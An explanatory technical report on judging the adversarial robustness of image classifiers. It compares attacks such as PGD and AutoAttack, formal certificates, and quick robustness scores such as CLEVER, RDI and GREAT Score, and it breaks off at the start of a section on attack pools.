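# Can a robustness measure that correlates across attacks certify a deep network?

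## Attacks, proofs and what a certificate promises

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Around 2013 two groups of researchers, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently showed that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can make the network give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that these changes take little computation to find but seldom occur by chance. A network can therefore do very well on ordinary test images and still fail on most of them once someone searches for such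 changes.

Researchers have two established ways to assess a network's robustness. They can attack it and count the failures, or they can prove mathematically that no allowed change to a given input alters the network's decision. Such a proof is called a certificate. Attacks need fairly little computation and run on networks of almost any size. Proofs need much more, and nobody can obtain them for many large networks. A score that correlates with the results of many different attacks is therefore an attractive substitute for a proof. Whether it can replace one depends on what attacks and proofs each establish.

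### Threat models and distances

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, such as which changes the attacker may make to the input. They argue that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its defence, because a designer cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret.

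A threat model usually limits how much the attacker can change an input. A norm measures the size of that change as a single number. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, that number is the largest change to any one pixel value. The maximum size allowed is called the radius, written ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

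Write f(x) for the class that the network f assigns to the input x. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x' within ε of x, f(x') = f(x).

The minimum adversarial distance, d*(x), is the size of the smallest change to x that alters the network's decision. The network is robust at x exactly when d*(x) is larger than ε, so computing d* would make attacks and certificates unnecessary. But d* is hard to compute. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common building block that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. No known method solves NP-complete problems in a manageable time in the worst case, so in practice people estimate d* or compute bounds on it.

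The definition compares the network's prediction at x' with its prediction at x and doesn't use the true class, so a network can be robust on an image it misclassifies. Robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, therefore counts only the images that the network classifies correctly and is robust on.

### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form popularized by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. PGD then runs as follows.

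1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α, upwards or downwards according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, project it back to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ norm this means trimming each pixel's total change to at most ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then start again from another random point.

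In symbols, one round is x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))], where L is the loss, y the correct class and Π the projection. The attack succeeds if it reaches a point that the network misclassifies.

The loss that PGD tries to maximize has many local maxima, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also conceded that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with far higher loss, and much of the later argument depends on that concession.

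PGD also fails for more mundane reasons. Croce and Hein (2020) identified two in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*: the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist. On one CIFAR-10 network they tested, accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but about 40% under other attacks at the same radius.

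Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself to the progress of the search.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, instead of the worst point within a fixed radius.
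- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It reads only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

In this report, an attack pool means running several attacks on the same input and keeping the best result, so an image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Pooling can help even when one attack is much stronger than the others. On one defended network, accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack alone and between 32% and 79% under each of the other three attacks, but it fell to 18.50% under all four together because they broke partly different images.

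Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. These results are good evidence that AutoAttack improves on defence designers' own evaluations, but they also show that an evaluation can look sound until someone tries a better attack. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not present it as conclusive.

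AutoAttack's fixed settings make it convenient, but they also mean that it isn't tailored to the defence being tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues hold that an evaluation without such attacks has very little value. All of these methods, including adaptive ones, are heuristic attacks, meaning searches that may miss adversarial examples that exist.

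### Bounds from above and from below

A successful attack proves an upper bound on d*, the size of the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. It produces an input x' that anyone can check by measuring its distance from x and running the network on it, and d* can be no larger than that distance. A failed attack gives no bound, because the result is the same whether no adversarial example exists or the search missed one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and no number of failed attacks can show that.

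A certificate gives a lower bound on d*. If someone proves that no change of size r or less alters the decision, then d* is larger than r. But if a proof attempt fails, the network may still be robust, as Marro and Lombardi point out. Suppose that for one image the best attack needs a change of 11/255 and the best proof covers changes up to 5/255. Then d* lies between the two, so the image is safe at a radius of 4/255 and unsafe at 12/255, but we don't know whether it is safe at 8/255.

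*SoK*, a survey of certification methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), puts the same relation in terms of margins. A margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong class. The network is robust if, for every wrong class, the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is above zero. An attack evaluates the margin only at the inputs it visits, so the smallest margin it finds cannot be below the true minimum. A verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a property over a whole set of inputs, typically computes a lower bound on that minimum.

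A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that has a counterexample. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe this as freedom from false positives. A verifier is complete if it settles every case given enough time, though that time may be impractically long. Probabilistic methods relax soundness slightly. They may certify an input that is not robust, but only with a small probability fixed beforehand, such as 0.1%.

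In the 2026 round of the annual competition for these programs, a verifier earned 10 points for either proving a property that holds or finding a valid counterexample. It earned nothing for a timeout or an answer of "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to prove its claim, since the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network.

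### A thousand images

Suppose a network classifies 920 out of 1,000 test images correctly. A pool of attacks, run at radius ε, breaks 300 of those and leaves 620. A sound verifier then proves the network robust on 410 of the 620 and runs out of time or returns "unknown" on the rest.

| Outcome at radius ε | Images | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on the unchanged image | 80 | Failure |
| Right answer, but an attack succeeds | 300 | Not robust, with a counterexample |
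| Right answer, and a proof succeeds | 410 | Robust, with a certificate |
| Right answer, no attack and no proof succeeds | 210 | Undecided |

The network's empirical robust accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly and no attack broke, is 62%. Its certified accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly and the verifier proved robust, is 41%. The true robust accuracy on these images lies between the two. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with bounded sensitivity, states this ordering as a general inequality. The true figure is 62% if the network is robust on all 210 undecided images and 41% if it is robust on none of them. The range can only narrow, as better attacks lower the upper figure and better verifiers raise the lower one.

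Real networks can have a far wider undecided band than this, or almost none. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at a radius of 8/255. They trained one on adversarial examples, the usual way to make a network hard to attack. It classified 73.55% of the unchanged images correctly, and 41.99% under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, an estimate from a small trial in which the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. A weak verifier is an unlikely explanation, because they used α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition. They trained the other network to be easy to verify. Its accuracy was 36.69% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy was 35.84%, which leaves less than one percentage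 point undecided.

Training the network to be easy to verify lowered its ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points, to 53.69%. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the same method at a radius of 0.1 lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.22 points and narrowed the band of undecided images to 0.02 points. The number of undecided images therefore depends partly on how people choose to train, and on harder tasks higher accuracy has given them a strong reason to choose the network that nobody can verify.

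### What a correlated measure might support

The dispute is over what we can infer about images like the 210 from a measure that correlates with attack results. It repeatedly involves three correlation coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation shows how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so it shows how consistently one measure rises with the other, regardless of the amount. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of items that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

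Two rankings can disagree more than a high coefficient suggests. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a τ of at least 0.81 between AutoAttack's ranking of CIFAR-10 networks and a ranking by a score that needs no attacks. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means that the two methods disagree about which network is better in nearly one pair in ten. A constant scaling error also leaves the coefficients unchanged. A measure that overestimated every distance by 10% would correlate perfectly with d*, but an image that it placed at 8.5/255 would have a true distance of about 7.7/255 and would be breakable at 8/255. Marro and Lombardi note that such an error is harmless if one knows its size and corrects for it. Finding its size requires comparing the measure with true distances, which are missing for the 210 images, so the comparison has to use other images, or other networks small enough to solve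 exactly.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that network A is more robust than network B. Rank correlation is direct evidence for that claim, which doesn't require judging any single image. Errors do little harm if they affect both networks about equally.

A claim that failures are rarer than some probability p requires a stated population of inputs and a sample from it. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Very small rates would take too many trials to verify. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. The failure rate on random inputs is also a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed, because attackers do not choose inputs at random.

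The strongest claim is that no failure exists within ε of a given input, and a single counterexample refutes it. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single counterexample cannot refute a reported robust accuracy, because the figure already allows for some failures. The figure also does not show where those failures are. In one experiment they deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing images that appeared to lie close to a decision boundary, and trained the network to resist attacks in the usual way. At a radius of 8/255, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. Changes of the same size restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted images whose wrong label the network had learned. Images chosen this way should be easy to flip, so 91%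 does not estimate everyday risk, but a network's average clearly need not describe the images an attacker would pick. A certificate for a particular image avoids this weakness because it does not rely on averages.

Researchers disagree about how much attacks and proofs can establish. Marro and Lombardi argue that agreement across attacks can be enough when proof takes too much computation, because a strong pool of attacks can determine very accurately whether a network is robust at an input, though without a formal guarantee. Mangal and colleagues hold that only proof is enough, because without it new attacks will keep overturning earlier evaluations. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object that even proof covers too little, because a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class but doesn't show whether the original prediction was correct or whether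 the input had already been tampered with.

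## Measures that estimate robustness without running attacks

An attack-independent measure is a robustness score computed without generating adversarial examples. Designers of these scores are dissatisfied with both attacks and proofs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that an attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the network. A network trained on adversarial examples from one attack may resist that attack and still fail against another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists more practical problems. Some papers report the success rate at a fixed radius and others the median size of the successful change, so readers cannot compare their results. Public libraries often contain re-implementations that nobody has checked against the original code, and some attacks succeed partly because of restarts and tuning that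 were not applied to competing attacks.

The ranking of networks under a single attack can change with the test images and the attack radius. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) ranked networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by their accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 random test images. Over 100 draws, the rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 test images averaged 0.907. On CIFAR-10, they compared the rankings at radii of 0.3 and 0.7 in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance) and found a Spearman correlation of 0.9485. A score that matched AutoAttack's ranking perfectly at one radius on one set of images would therefore also reproduce some differences between networks that are specific to that radius and those images.

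Robustness proofs are infeasible for many large networks, and Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, add that some users need an answer immediately. An operator may want to know whether the decision on a new image is fragile. A score that is quick to compute could show this without the delay of running an attack or a verifier.

### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues started from a theorem that does give a certificate. Take an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, and write s_k(x) for the network's score for class k. Let g_j(x) = s_c(x) − s_j(x) be the margin over another class j. The decision cannot change to j while g_j stays above zero. A Lipschitz constant L_j limits how fast the margin can vary. For any two points x and x' in a region,

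|g_j(x) − g_j(x')| ≤ L_j · ‖x − x'‖.

Setting x' = x₀ and x = x₀ + δ gives

g_j(x₀ + δ) ≥ g_j(x₀) − L_j · ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g_j(x₀)/L_j. The smallest of these ratios covers all the other classes at once:

d*(x₀) ≥ min over j ≠ c of g_j(x₀) / L_j.

A local Lipschitz constant L_j holds only within some distance R of the image, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 40, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the decision, provided R is at least 0.05. Overestimating L_j only makes the guarantee weaker than necessary, but underestimating it makes the claimed radius too large, and that radius may then contain adversarial examples.

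For a smooth function, L_j equals the largest size of the gradient of g_j in the region. Nobody can search the whole region for that maximum, since even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Weng and colleagues estimated the maximum from samples and called the result CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R = 5 of the image and compute the size of the gradient of g_j at each.
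2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point as the estimate of L_j.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate, and replace the result by R if it is larger than R.
6. Do the same for every other class and keep the smallest result.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. By one of its theorems, if the maximum of a large sample settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end-point, which suits a gradient that cannot exceed L_j. The fitted end-point can lie above every value in the sample, so the method partly corrects for missing the true maximum. Weng and colleagues also ran a goodness-of-fit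 test and, for nearly all images, found no conflict between the maxima and the fitted curve.

The CLEVER paper compares its score with two attacks on 11 networks. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on d*, the size of the smallest change that alters a network's prediction, so the score should be below the distances the attacks reached, and it usually was. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, while the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for that smallest change, needed 0.195 on average. Adding a defence that caps the output of each ReLU unit lowered these figures to 0.045 and 0.159, so the defence did not improve robustness by either measure.

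On Inception-v3, one of the ImageNet networks, up to 25% of the images had a score larger than a distance at which the CW attack had succeeded, so the score was not a valid lower bound for those images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. It was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with a single hidden layer. When the target was the class that network ranked second, the average score was 0.599, but the average distance of a successful attack was only 0.262.

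Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, put the general objection in a few words: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample takes any vulnerable network and places a staircase function in front of it, which rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255.

Rounding hardly changes an image, so the network works much as before and remains vulnerable. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then also zero, and the score rises to its cap, R. A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not apply to h. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theorem's condition, and narrowing the ramps can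 make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient as small as one likes.

This problem can also occur in a network without a staircase. CLEVER draws 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 points per class. If a steep band fills 10⁻⁸ of the sampled region, the probability that every point misses it is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^512,000, or about 99.5%. CLEVER would need about 69 million points for an even chance of hitting the band. Suppose the margin at the image is 2 and the band begins at a distance of 0.5, with a gradient of size 1 outside the band and 1,000 inside it. If the points all miss the band, the estimated constant is about 1 and the score is about 2. But the margin is at most 2.5 where the band begins, and it can fall to zero within another 0.0025. So d* may be barely above 0.5, a quarter of the score.

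A share of 10⁻⁸ is not especially small in thousands of dimensions. In a 3,072-dimensional ball, the points within 99% of the radius make up 0.99^3072 of the volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so nearly all samples drawn uniformly from the ball land close to its surface. With R = 5, the surface is more than ten times as far from the image as the CW attack had to go on the CIFAR-10 networks. The goodness-of-fit test does not address this problem because it uses only the sampled maxima.

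Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by defending how they compute gradients. They use the logits, the network's raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and so avoid the rounding to zero that the conversion can cause. They sample many random points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. For a layer without a useful gradient, such as the staircase, they borrowed a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had developed for attacks. It runs the layer normally to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the layer left its input unchanged. This is a fair approximation when the layer's output is close to its input. They also stressed that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own network processes an image.

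They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input filters, one that cuts each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and one that applies JPEG compression. With the second-ranked class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a filter, 0.102 with bit reduction and 0.115 with JPEG, so the filters no longer inflated the score. This answers the objection for staircases that the evaluator knows about, but not for a steep region that arises from the trained weights, where there is no separate layer to replace. Goodfellow's other objection, that CLEVER gives no warning when numerical problems spoil its estimate, still holds.

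The same paper derives a second version of the score from the curvature of the margin. If γ is the margin at the image, b the size of the gradient there, and a the largest curvature within the ball, the safe radius is (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages, 0.057 and 0.051, with the least likely class as the target. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because both versions rely on random samples, which could miss a narrow band where the margin changes steeply.

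### ROBY and RDI

Other measures start from feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes from images before it chooses a class. If the vectors of each class form a tight cluster, far from the clusters of other classes, it seems plausible that only a large change to an image could move its vector from one cluster to another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, turned this idea into a score. For each pair of classes, they add the spread within the two clusters and subtract the distance between their centres, then average over all pairs. A low score is supposed to mean a robust network. They tested ten architectures on each of three image collections, and Pearson's correlation between ROBY and the success rate of ℓ∞ PGD was between 0.89 and 0.97. Computing the score took about 1% of the time needed to run the attack.

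In their comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, adversarial training, the usual defence, barely changed the score. For ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the score on unaltered images from 0.2088 to 0.2061. For MobileNetV2 it raised the score from 0.3480 to 0.3567, which would mean that the training had made the network less robust. The scores varied much more between architectures, from 0.21 to 0.63. The score may therefore measure something that merely correlated with robustness in those ten networks.

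Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, traced part of ROBY's problems to a rescaling step that uses each network's own minimum and maximum, which makes scores hard to compare across networks. Their replacement, the Robustness Difference Index, doesn't need this step.

1. Pass the test images through the network, record their feature vectors, and group them by the class that the network predicts.
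2. Average the vectors in each group to find its centre. IntraD is the average distance from a vector to the centre of its own group, taken first within each group and then over the groups.
3. Average the centres to find an overall centre. InterD is the average distance from the group centres to it.
4. Compute RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust network. Song and colleagues tested six architectures on each of four image collections, seven on a fifth, and five speech-recognition networks. They attacked the image networks with PGD, a close relative of PGD, the CW attack and Square Attack, and averaged the four success rates. They report no correlation coefficient, but in their tables RDI and the attacks give the same order of robustness within every collection. The two rankings agree on all 91 within-collection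 pairs of networks, so Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ are both 1 in each collection. ROBY did badly on the same networks. On the MNIST networks, its Spearman correlation with robust accuracy works out at +0.37, when it should have been strongly negative. RDI took 4.43 seconds on average, while PGD took 133.39, about thirty times as long.

A perfect ordering means less when the attacks behind it are weak, as they were here. On CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 10 steps of 0.0025 at a radius of 0.1, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of what the threat model allowed. Square Attack had 200 rounds on the colour images, compared with 5,000 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks had only ordinary training, which normally leaves almost no robustness at so large a radius, yet between 9% and 25% of the attacks failed. Many of those attacks probably failed because they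 were too weak. Averaging the success rates instead of pooling the attacks also makes the networks look more robust than they are. RDI may be predicting which networks are hard to break with a short search rather than predicting d*. The sample is also narrow, and larger studies are needed to tell whether such an ordering holds on other kinds of network.

Stronger attacks would not remove a more basic limit, which a one-dimensional example makes plain. Suppose that each input is a single number, that the feature vector is also a single number, and that the class depends on its sign. The test inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Network A computes A(x) = x, and network B computes

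B(x) = x − 3 · max(0, 1 − |x − 1.1| / 0.05).

B equals A except between 1.05 and 1.15, where it dips as low as −1.9. The two networks have identical features at the four test inputs. The group centres are −1.5 and 1.5, IntraD is 0.5 and InterD is 1.5, so both networks have an RDI of (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67. But from the input 1, the nearest change of class is 1 away for A and about 0.07 away for B. At a radius of 0.1, A is robust on all four inputs and B is not.

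A few ReLU units can compute B exactly, so it is an ordinary network, though a contrived one. The same problem affects any score that depends only on a network's outputs at finitely many inputs. Two networks that agree at those inputs get the same score even if they differ elsewhere, so the score alone can't give a positive lower bound on d* that holds for every network. Adding more test inputs doesn't help, because a narrower notch can always fit between them. Gradients don't help either, because A and B have the same slope at all four points. Ruling out the notch requires information that constrains the network throughout the region, such as a Lipschitz constant derived from its weights or the bounds that a verifier computes.

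This argument shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. It is fair to say in RDI's defence that training does not aim to create small regions between test images where the network gives a different answer. But adversarial examples are already hard to find by chance in ordinary networks, as Brau and colleagues point out, so such regions are not unusual. The defence is also weaker if the network was trained to score well on RDI.

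### GREAT Score

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for a score that also relies on outputs alone. They take images from a generative model, which is a program that produces new images resembling those in its training data. For a generated image that is meant to show class c, they compute

g = √(π/2) · max{p_c − (largest p_k with k ≠ c), 0},

where p_k is the network's output for class k on a scale from 0 to 1. GREAT Score is the average of g over the generated images. Since √(π/2) is about 1.25, it can never exceed 1.25. Their main theorem covers any classifier whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. It states that the expected value of g is a certified lower bound on the average d*, in the ℓ2 norm, over the images that the generative model produces. An image that the network misclassifies counts as having a d* of zero. Li and colleagues also describe g as a certified radius for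 each generated image.

The theorem cannot hold for every such classifier. If a network ends in a softmax, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities, multiplying all its logits by 1,000 changes no decision, so d* stays the same for every image. But the probability of the leading class moves towards 1, and for a correctly classified image g moves towards 1.25, even if the image is right beside a class boundary. If the image's true distance is 0.01, g overstates it more than a hundredfold. The average of g would also be far too high on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks like those that Weng and colleagues attacked, where changes of around 0.2 are enough for an attack to succeed.

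The error in the proof is its Lipschitz constant, which comes from a lemma about smoothed functions. If h takes values between 0 and 1, then averaging h over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to its input gives a function that changes by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance. The network under test does no such averaging. The procedure's only Gaussian noise is the random vector that the generative model turns into an image, and the attacker changes the image, not that vector. The lemma would cover a classifier that averaged its outputs over noise added to each image, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would overwhelm an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

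Li and colleagues checked their bound on 20 generated images and one network, and g was below the distance found by the CW attack every time. This gives the theorem only limited support. The 17 CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison all had some robustness, and the average distance found by the CW attack ranged from 1.08 to 1.94. Because g cannot exceed 1.25, it will often be below the CW distance for such networks whether or not the theorem is sound. Sampling error is a smaller concern. For the 500 images they used, their formula guarantees an accuracy of only about ±0.8 with 95% confidence, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives about ±0.08.

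GREAT Score's usefulness for ranking networks depends on how well it correlates with measured robustness. Li and colleagues compared it with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, Spearman's correlation was 0.66. Two networks with similar robust accuracies, 74.50% and 72.91%, had GREAT Scores of 0.124 and 0.569 respectively. On five ImageNet networks the correlation was 0.8, although the ImageNet leaderboard figures were for ℓ∞ changes and GREAT Score's theorem concerns the ℓ2 norm.

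Calibrating the score raised the CIFAR-10 correlation to 0.90. Li and colleagues searched for the temperature that best aligned the scores with the distances found by the CW attack, where temperature is a number that sets how sharply the output layer separates the classes. The calibrated score is therefore no longer independent of attacks. The researchers also tried four designs of output layer, whose best correlations with RobustBench were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and adopted the last, so 0.90 is the best of four results on the same 17 networks. Changing the output layer can turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one because the score depends on how a network scales its outputs as well as on where its class boundaries lie.

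GREAT Score has two practical advantages. It took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image, while AutoAttack took 3.6 to 61 seconds. It also doesn't need the network's weights, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial service that returns only probabilities. Li and colleagues used it to score six gender-classification systems, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. They checked the result on one of them, DeepFace, with Square Attack. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without, in line with scores of 0.763 and 0.969. An ordinary verifier needs the weights, so a rough comparison between groups of users may be the best that an outside auditor can get.

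### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues claim less and define it more carefully. Their measure is the logit margin, the difference between a network's two highest logits, which is available as soon as the network has classified an image. Call it d_out(x). They do not present it as a bound on d*(x), and ask only when it puts images in the right order. In their definition, a network is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

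d*(x₁) ≤ d*(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to detect fragile inputs perfectly. Perfect detection means that for every radius ε and every finite set of inputs, there is a threshold λ such that the inputs with d* ≤ ε are exactly those with d_out ≤ λ.

To see that consistency is sufficient, take a set of inputs and call those with d* ≤ ε fragile. Let x₀ be the fragile input with the largest d*, and let λ = d_out(x₀) be its logit margin. An input in the set is fragile exactly when its d* is no larger than that of x₀, which by consistency happens exactly when its logit margin is no larger than λ.

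To see that consistency is necessary, suppose the network is not consistent. Leaving exact ties aside, there are then two inputs in the wrong order, where the one with the larger d* has the smaller logit margin. For example, x₁ might have a d* of 10/255 and a margin of 2, while x₂ has a d* of 6/255 and a margin of 3. At a radius of 8/255, x₂ is fragile and x₁ is not. A threshold has to be at least 3 to flag x₂, but then it also flags x₁, so no threshold separates them. The same argument works for any pair in the wrong order.

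The theorem guarantees that a threshold λ exists but does not give its value. Finding λ for a given radius requires distances for at least some images. By contrast, a Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance for each image. If the margin over every other class has Lipschitz constant L, then d* is at least d_out/L. This bound does not rank the images by distance, because an image far from the decision boundary can still have a small margin. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a Lipschitz constant therefore does not make a network margin-consistent.

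No real network meets the definition exactly, so they measured how nearly it holds, using Kendall's τ between the logit margin and an estimate of d*. They tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, all trained to be robust. For 30 of the 32, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. At a radius of 8/255, a threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images in these networks also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. This is useful for monitoring, but it still misses 5% of the fragile images, and an attacker would look for those.

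The two exceptions had a τ of 0.28 and 0.43, and for both of them the 95% threshold flagged about 83% of the robust images. The relation held across many training methods, but these two networks were trained with methods that try to directly increase the distance to the class boundary, which the logit margin is supposed to track. The network with 0.43 also had one of the highest robust accuracies in the CIFAR-10 group, at 63.89%, so a network can be robust without strong margin consistency. Ngnawé and colleagues partly repaired the failure by training a small extra network on 5,000 images to predict distances from feature vectors. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, but the extra network was trained on distances that came from an attack.

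Ngnawé and colleagues used the same attack, FAB from AutoAttack, to estimate all the distances in their study. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images that FAB placed beyond 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The two estimates agree well, but both rely on attacks and would be too high if those attacks missed the same adversarial examples. The researchers acknowledge that checking a network for margin consistency requires attacks that succeed on enough of its images. They offer no certificates, and suggest using the logit margin to choose which images to test with a stronger attack or a formal proof.

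## Pools of attacks compared with exact distances

Measuring how accurate an attack's distances are requires the true distances, which can be computed only for small networks. Marro and Lombardi computed them for 18 small networks, and their results are the strongest evidence that a pool of attacks could substitute for a proof. They wanted to know whether the pool's error is predictable enough to correct. If it is, an attack can be useful without finding the nearest adversarial example. They knew of only one similar comparison, which covered one attack, one network and 90 MNIST images.

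### The experiment

Marro and Lombardi took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning and an extra penalty that makes exact distances easier to compute. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. Even with ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of the images correctly.

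The pool contained PGD, the CW attack and five other methods:

- BIM is PGD without the random starting point.
- FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.
- DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats.
- The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, and follows the class boundary towards the original.
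- Uniform noise changes the pixels at random.

For each image, they kept the shortest ℓ∞ distance that any of the seven attacks found. They had spent about three months tuning the attacks' settings by hand on other images.

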